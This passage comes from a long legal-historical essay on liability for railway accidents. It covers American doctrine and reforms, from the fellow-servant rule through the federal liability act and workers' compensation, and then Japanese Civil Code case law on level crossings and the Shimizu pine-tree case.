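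South Carolina's judges had reached the same result in 1841. *Historical Study of Personal Injury Litigation* (Russell, 1991) identifies their ruling as the first American appeal decision to use the fellow-servant rule. But most American courts followed Massachusetts.

### A contract nobody had written down

Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw's opinion in *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation* depends on a distinction between strangers and people who have a contract with the employer. Public policy requires an employer to pay strangers for harm done by careless staff. Farwell had a contract, and Shaw presumed that it settled who bore which risks, although nobody had discussed them. He thought Farwell's wages already included some compensation for the danger.

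Shaw noted that nobody had brought such a claim before, but he rightly did not treat this as decisive. *Historical Development of Workmen's Compensation* (Williams and Barth, 1973) traces vicarious liability in English law back to about 1700 and finds nothing in the early cases, or in the reasons for them, that excluded a worker hurt by a colleague.

Shaw also argued from safety, saying that workers could watch each other, report a careless man and quit if the employer did nothing. He explained that passenger carriers had strict duties because of the advantage of "throwing the risk upon those who can best guard against it", and then used the same principle to leave the loss with the engine driver.

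Farwell's lawyers replied that the safety argument, which relied on workers watching each other, could not apply to men in different departments, far apart, who had no influence over each other. Shaw answered that no court could draw a line between departments. Two men at separate fires in a blacksmith's shop might work independently a few feet apart, while men in a ropewalk might work on the same rope hundreds of feet apart and out of sight. He added that the exemption came from the contract and did not depend on workers watching each other. He therefore stopped relying on the safety argument at the point where a railway worker would have challenged it.

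Shaw's own example makes the result look stranger. He was inclined to think that Farwell could have sued the track company for the switchman's mistake if a different company had owned the trains. The danger would have been the same, and Farwell would have had no more control over the switch, but he got no damages for his hand because one company owned both.

The agreed facts describe Whitcomb as a careful, long-serving employee who was "well known" to Farwell, which is hard to reconcile with Witt's view that the two had probably never met. But knowing a switchman's reputation does not help a driver see how he has left a switch. Nobody proved that Whitcomb had made a mistake. The company denied it, and the court assumed it in order to decide the legal question.

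Shaw gave no opinion on whether an employer would be liable for supplying a defective engine, and he noted that Farwell did not accuse the company of hiring an unsuitable switchman. Later courts developed both points into duties that employers owed personally, which allowed some injured workers to avoid the fellow-servant rule.

### Did the judges subsidise the railways?

Eight years after Farwell's case, Shaw decided *Brown v. Kendall*, in which a man raised a stick to separate his dog from another and hit the other dog's owner in the eye. Shaw held that the man had to pay only if he had been careless. Some historians see the two decisions as parts of one policy. Morton Horwitz and Lawrence Friedman, the leading members of what critics call the subsidy school, argued in the 1970s that American courts had replaced an older strict liability with a weak form of negligence, and that this helped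 young industries by leaving their victims to bear the cost.

Gary Schwartz, a law professor in California, tested the claim by reading every nineteenth-century tort opinion of the supreme courts of New Hampshire and California for a 1981 article. For another in 1989, he added South Carolina, Maryland and Delaware up to 1860. *The Torts History Scholarship of Gary Schwartz* (Rabin 2002) summarises his findings. The older cases, including those Horwitz had relied on, did not show a general rule of strict liability, so judges had little to abandon. Once railways and factories arrived, the courts held them to a high standard of care and were reluctant to rule that a victim's own carelessness defeated the lawsuit.

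Kansas, which was not one of Schwartz's states, provides another example. Jerry Fitzsimmons, a small boy, lost a leg while sitting on a railway turntable that older children were pushing round. Nobody had invited him onto it, but in 1879 the state's supreme court upheld a verdict in his favour.

Schwartz admitted that injured workers did not fit his account. He suggested that judges sympathized with sailors, who were plainly poor, and identified with railway passengers, who were like themselves, but felt no such connection to railway workers, who were neither plainly poor nor like the judges. Rabin finds this strained. A railway worker hit by a train on his day off would have had the same rights as any other pedestrian, so the judges cannot have objected to his class. Rabin thinks they saw an accident at work as a matter of contract, as Shaw did. Passengers had contracts too, but the old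 law of carriers and innkeepers already protected them.

Russell objects more fundamentally that appeal opinions are poor evidence of what happened to injured people, because few of them sued. In Chippewa County, Wisconsin, tort claims made up five of 291 civil suits between 1854 and 1864. In New York County's main trial court, they made up 32 of 5,102 judgments in 1870, and their share had grown to 11.8 per cent by 1910. Before then, a doctrine that was generous in the law reports had helped few victims.

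Russell also doubts Schwartz's choice of states. South Carolina invested mainly in farming and slavery, and 14 of its 18 personal injury decisions before 1860 concerned enslaved people, which Schwartz treated separately. Schwartz cites a South Carolina case about engine sparks as an example of strictness towards railways. In Russell's reading, the company lost because its charter did not allow steam engines on that stretch of line, so the case shows little about liability for accidents.

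*Blood on the Tracks* (Russell, 2023) draws on later evidence from trial courts and finds that people who sued street railway companies in the early twentieth century lost about half their cases and won very little when they succeeded. Russell compares the cost to the companies to a flea bite. Even so, unlike the subsidy school, he sees no deliberate effort to subsidise the industry.

Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, accepts that strict liability came before negligence, which Schwartz denied, but rejects the idea that judges were choosing between social classes. He argues that courts moved towards negligence because locomotives injured people more severely than horses had, so strict liability would have cost much more, and because society valued the railways highly. This is hard to distinguish in practice from a subsidy, since judges who limit liability because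 an industry is useful are helping that industry, whatever they feel about its owners.

The subsidy argument is strongest for railway workers, whose claims failed even when the company's staff had plainly been careless, and weakest for passengers and neighbours of the line, many of whom could also rely on statutes.

### States legislate for cows and haystacks

Maryland passed a railway liability law on 20 March 1839, less than five months after Prussia. *An act to repair injuries done by Rail Road Carriages and Engines* made railway companies pay for livestock they killed or injured and for fires their engines or carriages caused, unless they proved that neither they nor their agents had been negligent. The Prussian minister had first planned the same rule, known as presumed fault, and Savigny had argued against it.

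The procedure mattered as much as the rule. A farmer could bring a claim of up to $50 before a single justice of the peace, and a claim of up to $100 before the magistrates' court. He sued in the county where the damage happened, and he could serve the summons on a train conductor. If the company ignored two summonses, the court could decide the case in its absence.

The act did not help a passenger with a broken leg or a brakeman who had lost an arm. It also did not impose strict liability, so in the invented derailment the farmer would lose if the railway proved that it had fitted and maintained a good spark arrester.

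Massachusetts went further on liability for fires. An 1840 act made railways strictly liable for fires started by their engines, and in 1847 Shaw read it broadly enough to cover a house across the street from the building that had caught fire first. The decision counts against the view that he simply sided with the railways, and it suggests that he was more willing to put the cost on a company when a legislature had told him to.

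Where no such statute applied, courts could be much less helpful to claimants. American Heritage describes a ruling that held a negligent railway responsible only for the nearest buildings, because the connection with the others was too remote.

Families' right to sue over a relative's death also developed piecemeal. New York passed its version of Lord Campbell's Act in 1847, then in 1849 limited awards to $5,000. In 1894 voters approved a new state constitution that forbade such limits.

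Farmers in the Granger movement attacked the railways' prices and power in the 1870s, as did the Populists in the 1890s. American Heritage links these campaigns to a wave of state laws that removed the companies' defences. Missouri made railways that failed to fence their tracks pay double for the animals they killed, and in 1887 it made railways strictly liable for spark fires.

Some states changed the fellow-servant rule, usually for railways only. Richter and Forer (1951), in *Railroad Industry and Work-Incurred Disabilities*, date the first employers' liability act to Iowa in 1862, though Georgia had changed the rule for its railways a few years before. Kansas followed in 1874. Under these acts a brakeman could sue the railway for a switchman's mistake, but he still had to prove the mistake.

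Railway companies challenged the new laws as unconstitutional. Pew, an American research organisation, lists disputes over wrongful death, workplace accidents, engine sparks and cattle. The companies mostly lost in the Supreme Court, which upheld Missouri's double damages in 1885, the Kansas act in 1888 and Missouri's fire law in 1897. The Court allowed legislatures to single out railways because railways were unusually dangerous. A law for one industry was therefore less likely to be struck down than a law for all of them, so even reformers who wanted more had a reason to proceed in small steps.

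### Couplers and brakes

Until the 1890s most American freight cars were joined by a link and a pin. A brakeman stood between two cars as they came together, guided the iron link into its socket and dropped the pin through it. If he was slow, he could lose fingers or be crushed. Other brakemen ran along the roofs of moving trains to turn the hand brakes.

Safer equipment existed. Eli Janney had patented a coupler that locked on impact, and George Westinghouse had developed air brakes that the driver could control from the engine. Liability gave the companies little reason to buy them, because courts generally held that a brakeman knew the danger of link-and-pin couplers and had accepted it.

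Even a conscientious railway faced a coordination problem. Freight cars travelled across the country on other companies' lines, and an automatic coupler helped little if the next car had a different kind. Each company would have paid for its own couplers, but the benefit depended on what the others bought. The industry's car builders had agreed on a standard type in 1887, but most owners were slow to fit it.

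The Safety Appliance Act of 2 March 1893 required interstate railways to fit couplers that locked automatically and that workers could release without going between the cars. It also required enough air brakes for the driver to control the train's speed without brakemen on the roofs. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, extended the original deadline of January 1898 to August 1900.

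Section 8 added a liability rule to the technical rules. A worker injured by a car that violated the act was not treated as having assumed the risk, even if he knew about the fault and stayed in the job. This removed one defence for one kind of accident, but employers could still use contributory negligence and the fellow-servant rule.

The courts nearly made the Safety Appliance Act of 1893 ineffective. In August 1900 a brakeman named Johnson tried to couple an engine to a dining car in Utah. Both had automatic couplers, but the two types did not work together, so he had to step between the vehicles and guide the couplers by hand, and he lost the hand. A federal appeal court held that the company had complied because each vehicle had an automatic coupler. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 1904 because the purpose of the act was to keep men out from between the cars. In 1908 it held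 that the duty was absolute, so a railway with a defective coupler was in breach even if it had been careful.

According to the Commission's returns, coupling accidents killed more than 400 workers and injured about 11,000 in 1893. By 1902 the deaths had fallen by more than half, and deaths and injuries together totalled little more than 2,000, although the railways employed about a third more people. No other reform in the American record was followed by such a clear fall in the injury it targeted.

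The new equipment deserves more of the credit than section 8, which could only work through lawsuits after an accident. But the number of railway workers killed each year still rose from about 2,700 in 1893 to more than 4,500 in 1907, because traffic grew and men continued to die under wheels, in collisions and in falls, and the coupler rule could not protect track workers.

### The federal liability act, twice

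In 1906 Congress replaced the general law for all employees of interstate railways. The new act removed the fellow-servant rule and let a careless worker recover a reduced amount. In January 1908 the Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four. Congress could regulate interstate commerce, but the act also covered workers whose jobs had nothing to do with it.

President Theodore Roosevelt told Congress in 1907 that leaving the whole loss with the victim's family was "a form of social injustice", and that the United States lagged behind every European country. Some in Congress disagreed. Richter and Forer quote Parker of New Jersey, who argued in 1908 that no contract except perhaps marriage went deeper into personal rights than employment. Parker also said he would prefer a compensation law, but Richter and Forer consider this insincere because he opposed the only reform that could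 pass at the time.

The second Federal Employers' Liability Act, of 22 April 1908, met the court's objection by covering only workers injured while employed in interstate commerce. It made the railway liable for negligence by any of its staff and let juries reduce damages in proportion to the worker's own fault. If the railway had broken a federal safety law, neither the worker's carelessness nor assumption of risk counted against him. The act also voided contracts meant to evade it, so American railway workers gained in 1908 roughly what Prussian ones had gained in 1869. The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in January 1912.

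Assumption of risk remained a defence in other cases until Congress abolished it in 1939. Until then, a worker who had stayed in a job with a known danger could lose a claim even if the railway had been negligent.

By 1912 the states had started to compensate injured workers regardless of fault, and railway workers could have received the same kind of compensation. A federal commission recommended it that year, and the Senate passed a bill. The House passed a different version, and the bill died in 1913.

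State compensation laws could not fill the gap. In March 1917 the Supreme Court let the widow of Jacob White claim under New York's compensation act. White had been a night watchman for the New York Central Railroad, guarding materials for a new station, and the court held that this was not interstate commerce. Two months later it ruled on the claim of James Winfield, a track worker for the same company, who had lost the sight of an eye when a stone flew up as he packed earth under the rails. Winfield's work did count as interstate commerce, so only the federal act applied, and he got nothing because nobody had been negligent. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that the federal act should add to state compensation rather than replace it.

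| | Interstate railway worker, federal act | Most other workers, state compensation |
|---|---|---|
| What the worker had to prove | the railway's negligence or its breach of a safety law | that the accident arose from the job |
| Effect of ordinary carelessness by the worker | smaller award | none |
| Payment | the full loss, including pain | part of lost wages, up to a ceiling |
| Who decided a dispute | a court, usually with a jury | in most states, a commission |

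In the invented derailment, where nobody knows the cause, the brakeman's compensation would thus have depended on where his train was going. If it carried freight from New York to Ohio, he would have had to prove negligence and would probably have lost. If his job was entirely local, the state scheme would have paid him.

### Why the railway unions stayed with fault

The federal act gradually became more favourable to workers. After 1939 railways had few defences left, and the Supreme Court discouraged judges from taking cases away from juries. In 1957 it held that a railway was liable if its negligence had played any part in the injury, "even the slightest". Railway unions came to prefer the act to fixed payments, and it is still in force.

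In 1949 the American Bar Association proposed moving railway workers to the state compensation schemes. Justice Felix Frankfurter had called the existing law a "cruel and wasteful mode of dealing with industrial injuries", and a Railroad Retirement Board study of injuries from 1938 to 1940 had recommended a federal compensation scheme. Richter and Forer, who wanted to keep the 1908 act, noted that the campaign to replace it had started when juries began to award large sums. They called state payments "shockingly meager" and said workers often had to go to court for those too. They blamed the railways for the volume of litigation that annoyed Frankfurter, saying the companies resisted claims they clearly owed.

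Defenders of the federal act fairly argue that laws should be compared in operation rather than on paper, but that also applies to the act itself. A large verdict for one brakeman does not show what happened to another who could not prove negligence. The federal act pays more to workers who can prove some fault, while workers' compensation pays something to nearly everyone, usually sooner. Which is better for the typical injured worker depends on how many can prove fault, so the federal act looked better as courts relaxed that test.

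Richter and Forer noted that English law had by then given injured workers access to both remedies. The American proposals would have made railway workers give up one to get the other.

### Compensation in the states

Williams and Barth describe employers' liability acts as the first step away from judge-made rules. In the early twentieth century, most states replaced these acts with workers' compensation. White (2014), in *The Emergence and Doctrinal Development of Tort Law, 1870–1930*, attributes the change to the large number of accidents and the tiny sums victims recovered.

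That explains why reformers were angry, but not why employers agreed to workers' compensation. Fishback and Kantor argue that employers, workers and insurers all expected to gain from it. Employers' liability acts had made lawsuits riskier for employers, and a fixed schedule of payments was easier to plan for. Many workers had wanted more accident insurance than private companies would sell them.

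New York's 1910 workers' compensation act covered a list of especially dangerous jobs. Earl Ives, a switchman on the South Buffalo Railway, hurt his ankle that September and claimed under it. The railway conceded the facts but argued that the act was unconstitutional. On 24 March 1911, in *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway*, New York's highest court struck the act down, holding that making an employer pay when it had done nothing wrong took its property without due process of law. The judges acknowledged the case for reform but thought the constitution prevented it.

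The next day a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 garment workers. The state amended its constitution in 1913 and passed a new act soon afterwards.

Other states had already got round the problem by making their schemes optional. An employer who stayed out had to face juries without the three defences, so most large employers had a good reason to join. Witt counts 39 states that followed New York by the end of the decade, and Mississippi was the last to do so, in 1948.

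In the White case of 1917, the Supreme Court upheld even compulsory schemes. It reasoned that nobody has a permanent right to a particular rule of liability, and that the act gave each side something in return. The employer had to pay even when not at fault but no longer risked a large verdict, and the worker gave up the chance of full damages for an assured payment. Germany had imposed the same exchange in 1884, but in the United States the courts had to uphold it before anybody could rely on it.

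Workers' compensation did not reduce the total number of injury suits. White finds that litigation kept growing in the first two decades of the twentieth century. Cities grew, more lawyers worked for a share of the award, and people hurt by defective products began to sue the manufacturers.

### How much more the families received

By Fishback and Kantor's figures, the half of bereaved families who were paid at all under the negligence system received about a year's income, but the worst-off got far less. Crystal Eastman, a lawyer, investigated the 526 work deaths in and around Pittsburgh in the year from July 1906 and found that more than half the families of the married men received $100 or less from the employer.

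Once states adopted workers' compensation, nearly every covered family with dependants received a payment. Fishback and Kantor estimate that the average payment after an accident, counting those who had previously received nothing, rose by 75 to 200 per cent, depending on the state and the kind of injury.

Workers paid for part of workers' compensation through lower wages. Fishback and Kantor's 1995 study compared wages in states before and after they adopted the laws. In coal mining and lumber, non-union wages fell by enough to cover much of the cost of the new benefits. Unions largely prevented such cuts for their members. A small, steady deduction in exchange for reliable cover may be a good trade for a family with few savings, but it contradicts the reformers' slogan that the product, rather than the worker, would bear the cost of the accident.

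Keir Hardie had predicted such cuts in the British debate. He turned out to be right about non-union labour in America.

### Did workplaces become safer?

In 1976 James Chelius published one of the first statistical tests of the effect of replacing negligence with workers' compensation. He compared death rates from machinery accidents across states in the early twentieth century and allowed for the national trend. The rates fell after states made the change, as the reformers had expected.

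Fishback's 1987 study had the opposite result. He used state death rates in coal mines from 1903 to 1930, accounting for differences in mining methods and safety regulation. The fatal accident rate was roughly a fifth higher where a state had moved to compensation. Better reporting complicates the German figures for minor injuries, but it probably does not explain this increase, because deaths are hard to conceal or invent.

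The two results can both be right. At that time a coal miner usually worked in his own "room" underground and earned money by the ton. He decided when to stop digging and prop the roof, and a foreman might look in once a day. Time spent on props reduced his earnings. If an accident meant a steady payment to his family instead of a doubtful lawsuit, he had slightly less reason to stop digging. The company could have reduced the risk by supervising every room, but Fishback thinks this would have cost more than the additional compensation.

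In a factory the employer controlled more of the danger. It could protect everyone who worked near a gear wheel by covering it once, and a foreman could see whether the men used the cover. Making the employer pay therefore had more effect there.

Some of the fall in factory deaths probably had other causes. U.S. Steel, for example, had started a safety programme before any state made it pay compensation, and large firms copied each other. Chelius's comparison with the national trend accounts for changes that affected all states equally, but not for the possibility that employers in the states that passed laws early were already interested in safety.

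The most favourable estimate for compensation comes from a much later period. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi (1989) combined records of workplace deaths in the 1980s with data on individual workers' wages and the benefits their states offered. They concluded that without workers' compensation the death rate at work would be more than a fifth higher. They had no modern American state without compensation to observe, so the estimate relies on extrapolating from the effect of higher or lower benefits to the effect of having none.

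Studies of claims from the same decade seem to show the opposite. Alan Krueger found in 1990 that when benefits rose by 10 per cent, the share of workers who drew them rose by about 7 per cent. Higher benefits may make people less careful, but they also make it more worthwhile to report a strained back or to stay at home with one. Few workers would risk death for a larger pension. Better benefits could therefore produce more claims and fewer deaths.

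The way insurance is priced affects employers' incentive to prevent injuries. John Ruser (1985) found that in manufacturing, higher benefits increased injuries less in industries with large firms. Large firms' premiums closely follow their own accident records, whereas a small firm pays roughly the average for its trade, much as German firms did in their associations.

Evidence from the railways cannot resolve the conflict between the coal and manufacturing findings. A brakeman often worked out of his foreman's sight, like a miner, but the company chose his couplers and brakes. All interstate lines have worked under the same federal act since 1908, so economists cannot compare lines that moved to compensation with lines that did not.

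## Japan: railway accidents decided under the general Civil Code

Japan opened its first railway, between Tokyo and Yokohama, in 1872, a year after the German Empire passed its liability act. Japanese lawmakers borrowed heavily from German and French law over the next decades but did not copy that act. They wrote a short chapter on wrongful harm into the Civil Code of 1898 and left judges to apply it to railway accidents.

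Matsumoto (2015), in *Tort law in Japan*, reports that the compilers of the Civil Code explicitly left the courts to adjust its tort provisions as society changed. No railway liability act followed, and Japan still appears to have none.

### The articles a victim could use

Under Article 709, the general rule of negligence, anyone who intentionally or negligently infringes another person's right must pay for the resulting damage. The drafters added the requirement of a "right" because they feared that a looser rule would discourage ordinary business.

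Article 715 makes an employer liable when an employee negligently harms someone in the course of work, unless the employer proves that it took due care in choosing and supervising the employee. But the article has no fellow-servant rule, so a brakeman injured by a coworker's negligence could use it against his own company.

Under article 717, if a defect in the construction or upkeep of a structure on land injures somebody, the occupier must pay unless it proves that it took care to prevent the harm. If it proves this, the owner must pay and has no such defence. Nakayama (1977), in *鉄道企業の「無過失」賠償責任*, a study of railway liability at level crossings, traces this rule to a compromise in the drafting committee. The draft had named only the occupier, and some members thought it was better in Japan to hold owners responsible. No court applied article 717 to a level crossing until 1951, although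 it looks like an obvious basis for claims because a railway normally owns its track.

The Commercial Code of 1899 added a rule of presumed fault for passengers. A carrier had to pay for a passenger's injury unless it proved that neither it nor its staff had neglected their duty of care.

The victim's own carelessness could reduce the damages under the Civil Code, but it did not automatically defeat the claim.

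### An escape clause that almost stopped working

Funahashi Jun'ichi, a law professor at Kyushu, surveyed railway and tram decisions from 1912 onwards in *判例に現れたる鐵道及び電鐵交通事故* (1935). Most of the decisions came from the Great Court of Judicature, Japan's highest court until 1947. Funahashi found that the employer's defence under article 715 had become nearly useless to railways.

The leading case, from 1914, involved the Tosa Electric Railway, a city tram company. The company had hired the employee responsible under rules approved by the prefectural governor. The court held that this did not prove due care, because a tram company also had to check whether an applicant's character suited the job. It added that careful supervision could not excuse a company that had chosen its employee badly. Funahashi pointed out that, on this reasoning, an employee who causes an accident has shown that his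 character was unsuitable, so the company must have been careless in hiring him.

The court did accept the defence in 1917, after a freight train on the state railway killed a five-year-old. The driver had earned excellent marks in training, had never had an accident and was trusted to supervise a staff dormitory. His superiors sometimes rode with the drivers, held monthly safety meetings and made the men read the posted warnings before every shift. Funahashi treats the case as an exception. In the later highest-court decisions he collected, the judges focused on whether the employee had been careless and largely assumed that the employer was at fault for choosing him.

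The judges had reached a result close to the vicarious liability that English and American companies owed to strangers, without any change to the text of article 715.

### What a careful driver had to do

The victim still had to show that an employee had been careless. Criminal trials made this easier. Prosecutors often charged drivers with causing death or injury by negligence, and until the reforms after the Second World War a victim could attach a claim for damages to the criminal case. Matsumoto explains that the victim could rely on the evidence that the prosecutor and the investigating judge had collected. This partly solved the problem of finding out what had happened inside a railway company.

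The courts also set a very high standard of care. In 1916 a driver saw a man walking along the track more than 100 metres ahead and assumed he would step aside. He sounded the emergency whistle only when the man was about 18 metres away, and the train killed him. The court held that the driver's negligence began when he first saw the man and did nothing.

Seven years later, a train killed a child just over a year old who was playing on the line. The driver could have seen the child from about 220 metres away. His lawyers argued that a one-year-old would not understand a whistle. The judges replied that a whistle might have alerted someone who could have pulled the child off the track, and that the driver should in any case have slowed down or stopped.

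A driver could not excuse himself by pointing to other duties. In December 1931 the court upheld the conviction of a driver whose train had hit fallen rocks just outside a tunnel. A trainee was at the controls, but the driver could have seen the rocks from his own side of the cab and told the trainee to brake. The court did not accept the timetable as an excuse either.

The court repeatedly held that obeying the safety regulations was not enough. Railway workers also had to take whatever care experience, custom or common sense required, even if no rule mentioned it. A victim could therefore win against a company whose staff had broken no safety rules.

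### When the company itself had been careless

A victim could also sue the railway under article 709 for its own failings, without blaming any particular employee. In a case decided in 1920, a train ran onto rocks that had fallen from a hillside at night, and a passenger died. Another train had passed safely about an hour earlier. The state argued that it could not have foreseen the fall, but earth or rock had come down on the line eight times since 1897. The court held that the state should have protected the track and patrolled it at night, although no regulation required patrols.

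Victims found it harder to win compensation for accidents at level crossings. In 1926 the court overturned a judgment against the state over an accident at a crossing with no watchman after ten at night and no lit warning sign. It reasoned that a watchman at every crossing would be safest but that money was limited, so a railway could take into account the care the public ought to show. It described many warning signs as merely a kindness to careless people. A railway would have to do more where, for example, a bend in the road brought travellers to the crossing without warning.

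The judges partly departed from this position in 1932. An Ise Electric Railway train had hit a car at a crossing and killed two of its passengers, a mother and her child. Houses, a hedge and temple grounds hid the track, and even the company's own driver considered the place extremely dangerous, but the company had put up only a warning sign. The court accepted that the company should have provided a watchman, a gate or a bell. National regulations required such equipment only at busy crossings with poor visibility, but the court did not treat them as decisive. It also refused to reduce the family's damages because the driver of the car might have been careless.

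### Funahashi's case against blaming the staff

Funahashi approved of making companies pay but disliked how the courts did it. The courts compared the victim's fault with the employee's and demanded a great deal from both.

Ordinary people are sometimes slightly careless near a railway. He argued that if the law treats every such slip as fault, it holds the public to the standard of an ideal person, and victims who fall short have to bear their own losses.

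He thought employees were treated even more harshly. He argued that judges should consider a driver's pay, hours and rest before calling him negligent, because he is "a human being and not a monster". He cited a freight driver who had worked for more than ten hours without a break in an engine cab in midsummer, mistaken a scheduled stop for a station he could run through, and crashed into the buffers. In 1925 the highest court still convicted the driver but replaced his prison sentence with a fine of 100 yen.

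Using article 715 to protect victims has a flaw, because a court can compensate them only by finding that a railwayman was negligent. The more generous courts are to victims, the more often they must blame railwaymen. A strict liability act would let a court order the company to pay without deciding whether the railwayman was at fault.

Since Japan had no such act, Funahashi proposed to reach the same result through article 709. He argued that a company that runs dangerous trains with fallible staff should know that accidents will happen. If it knows, it accepts the harm intentionally, and if it does not know, it is negligent. Either way, it should pay and treat the payments as an operating cost. He added that permission to run trains does not settle who should bear the damage. The Munich court had reasoned similarly about sparks.

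### The warlord's pine tree

In a dispute over a tree, the courts had already treated permission and compensation as separate questions. They started from a rule unfavourable to neighbours, set in the *Osaka Alkali* case of 1916. Evans and Ramseyer's *Japan v. Shimizu* describes how a chemical company in that case argued that it had fitted the best available equipment against air pollution. The Osaka appeal court held it liable anyway, under something close to strict liability. The highest court rejected that approach and held that a company that takes reasonable care is not negligent.

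Shimizu Rinmo was a banker and local politician in Yamanashi, west of Tokyo. According to legend, the sixteenth-century warlord Takeda Shingen had rested his banner against a pine on what was now Shimizu's land. When the state planned a railway nearby, Shimizu wrote in May 1902 to ask for a different route or compensation. The railway office answered that the line would go around the tree and would not harm it. The line opened in 1904, and the pine died in 1914. Shimizu blamed the smoke from the locomotives.

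He asked for 2,000 yen for the tree and 1,000 yen for his distress, and he sued in January 1917 after the government refused. He won in the district court and again on appeal, where the ministry failed to send a lawyer to the hearing. On 3 March 1919 the highest court upheld the decision. It ruled that even someone exercising a legal right must stay within reasonable limits, and must pay if he burdens others beyond what society generally expects them to tolerate.

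The judgment was one of the earliest Japanese uses of abuse of rights, a European doctrine under which a person can be liable for exercising a lawful right in an unreasonable way. It also left railway neighbours in a better position in Japan than in England, because in Japan the right to run trains did not by itself excuse the harm the trains caused.

The rule was still not strict liability. Evans and Ramseyer read the judgment as weighing the cost of precautions against the harm they would have prevented and its likelihood, much like the test in the English *Fremantle* case. A Japanese railway that could not have protected a tree at reasonable cost might therefore have avoided paying damages.

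Shimizu then had to prove what the tree was worth. In 1921 the district court awarded him 499 yen. The next year the Tokyo appeal court cut this to 72.60 yen, with 50 yen for his distress and 22.60 yen for the pine, which it valued only as timber. The judges may have been right to ignore the legend, because the tree was apparently only about 160 years old and Takeda Shingen had died in 1573.

In September 1925 the district court set the costs of the case at about 241 yen and ordered Shimizu to pay 90 per cent of them. He lost roughly 145 yen overall, before any fees for his own lawyer. His case shaped Japanese law for a century, but a neighbour whose tree had died would have had little financial reason to sue.

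### Liability without fault, in theory

Some Japanese scholars thought these adjustments to the fault rule did not go far enough. Sugasawa's (2020) history of the debate, *無過失責任論と危険責任論の現状と課題(1)*, starts with Ishizaka Otoshirō and Suehiro Izutarō, who argued that industry based on steam, electricity and similar forces injures people however careful it is. Like Holmes, they thought companies could recover the cost of these injuries through their prices.

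Okamatsu Santarō published the major work on the subject in 1916, the year of the *Osaka Alkali* judgment. He surveyed German, Austrian, French and other European law and concluded that fault should remain the general rule, with strict liability as an exception. He did not believe a single principle could explain every exception.

He rejected the idea that causing harm is enough to create liability, because causes alone do not show who ought to pay or how much. He also considered fairness too vague to be a test. Two narrower principles seemed more useful to him:

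- **Danger liability** applies when the law permits a business or activity that creates a special danger to other people. Okamatsu included railways, mines, steamships, electricity companies, cars and aircraft.
- **Liability for gain** applies when somebody makes a special profit by special means and should bear the losses that come with it.

Okamatsu went further than Savigny by including steamships. Sugasawa objects that Okamatsu never explained what makes a danger "special". Without a definition, a judge or legislator cannot tell whether a new machine belongs on the list.

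Wagatsuma Sakae, the most influential of the later writers on the Civil Code, tried to base danger liability on its existing text. He argued that article 717 reflected the principle and that "structure on land" should cover all the installations of a modern business, including vehicles. He even wanted to apply the article to companies that operated cars and aircraft.

Sugasawa finds this reading hard to justify. It is unclear how an aircraft becomes a structure on land because a company owns it, or why a private car of the same weight and speed should fall outside the rule. Wagatsuma also dropped the requirement of a special danger. This was probably unavoidable, because article 717 covers ordinary walls and buildings as well as dangerous machines.

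### Courts turn to article 717

After the Second World War, the courts took up a more modest version of this idea in claims over level-crossing accidents. Nakayama reviewed the judgments and found that victims won far more often after the war than before, mainly because courts applied a different article.

Until 1919, nearly all judgments on crossing accidents under article 715 found a driver or crossing keeper negligent, but afterwards fewer than half did. This seems to conflict with Funahashi's picture of harsh courts, but his survey covered all kinds of railway accidents and many criminal cases, while Nakayama looked only at damages claims from crossing accidents.

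Nakayama blames the decline partly on speed. The faster a train goes, the less its driver can do after seeing a car on the track, so it is harder to prove that he did anything wrong. Railways also closed crossings or installed automatic equipment, which left fewer keepers to blame. Many scholars also disliked article 715 because a company that had paid the victim could try to recover the money from its employee.

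Courts therefore turned to the company's own duty under article 709 to install gates or alarms. They limited this duty because fully equipping every crossing might have made it impossible to run a railway. The company was at fault only if the crossing was fairly dangerous.

From 1951 some judges extended the railways' liability through article 717, which made a railway pay for a defective crossing even if it had not been negligent. They found defects in most of the crossings that came before them. When a court also considered article 709 in the same case, it always found that the company was not at fault under that article.

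The Supreme Court confirmed the approach on 23 April 1971. It reasoned that a level crossing exists to let trains run while keeping the road safe, so the track and the safety equipment form one structure. A crossing that lacks necessary safety equipment is therefore defective. The court said judges should decide what equipment is necessary by considering the visibility, the amount of road traffic and the number of trains. The transport ministry's standards did not require equipment at the crossing in question, but the court treated them as a minimum and held that compliance did not protect the railway from liability.

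### One crossing, two accidents

Nakayama agreed that railways should pay more often, but he thought the word "defect" hid the rule the courts were applying. He illustrated this with two hypothetical accidents at a crossing with a working alarm and gate.

If a small child slips under the bar at a crossing and a train kills him, Nakayama expects the courts to award the parents some compensation, but less than the full amount if they had failed to watch him. To award anything, a judge would have to find that the crossing was defective because nothing stopped a child from getting past the bar.

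If an adult driver, lost in thought, later smashed through the closed gate and died, the courts would reject a claim over the death and say that the crossing had no defect. But the danger of a crossing depends on its layout and traffic, so the same crossing cannot be defective in one case and not in another.

A judge could avoid the contradiction by calling the crossing defective in both cases. The driver's family would still lose, because a barrier against small children would not have stopped his car. But a child could get past the equipment at almost any crossing, so almost every crossing in Japan would be defective, and the term would no longer distinguish one crossing from another.

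According to Nakayama, the underlying rule is that the railway pays for harm to road users in crossing accidents unless the cause was force majeure or the road user acted intentionally. It pays less or nothing if the road user was grossly negligent. He compares this to section 1 of the German act of 1871, though his version is more favorable to victims because ordinary carelessness would not reduce their damages.

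The argument exposes a weakness in the 1971 reasoning, but it depends on his prediction about the child. His own footnotes list a few judgments that found no defect, so railways could still win some cases on that ground. In the 1970s the law was probably close to, but not quite, strict liability.

Nakayama wanted parliament to enact his rule. Until it did, he would have applied article 709 and treated the railway as at fault in every crossing accident, because a railway can always foresee such accidents and has a duty to take every measure against them. Funahashi had suggested something similar four decades earlier. Nakayama admitted that this stretches "fault" as badly as the courts had stretched "defect", but he preferred it because it at least places the duty on the railway openly.

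He also suggested a separate right for local residents to demand gates or alarms, based on the same factors that courts used to find defects. This would have dealt with a limit of the case law, under which judges can assess a crossing only after somebody has been hurt there.

### Statutes for workers and mines

Judges had less to do with compensation for workers, because parliament intervened earlier. The Factory Act of 1911, in force from September 1916, required factory owners to support workers injured at work, and the families of those who died, unless the worker had been grossly negligent. Nobody had to prove that the employer was at fault. At first the act mainly covered factories with at least 15 workers and dangerous factories of any size.

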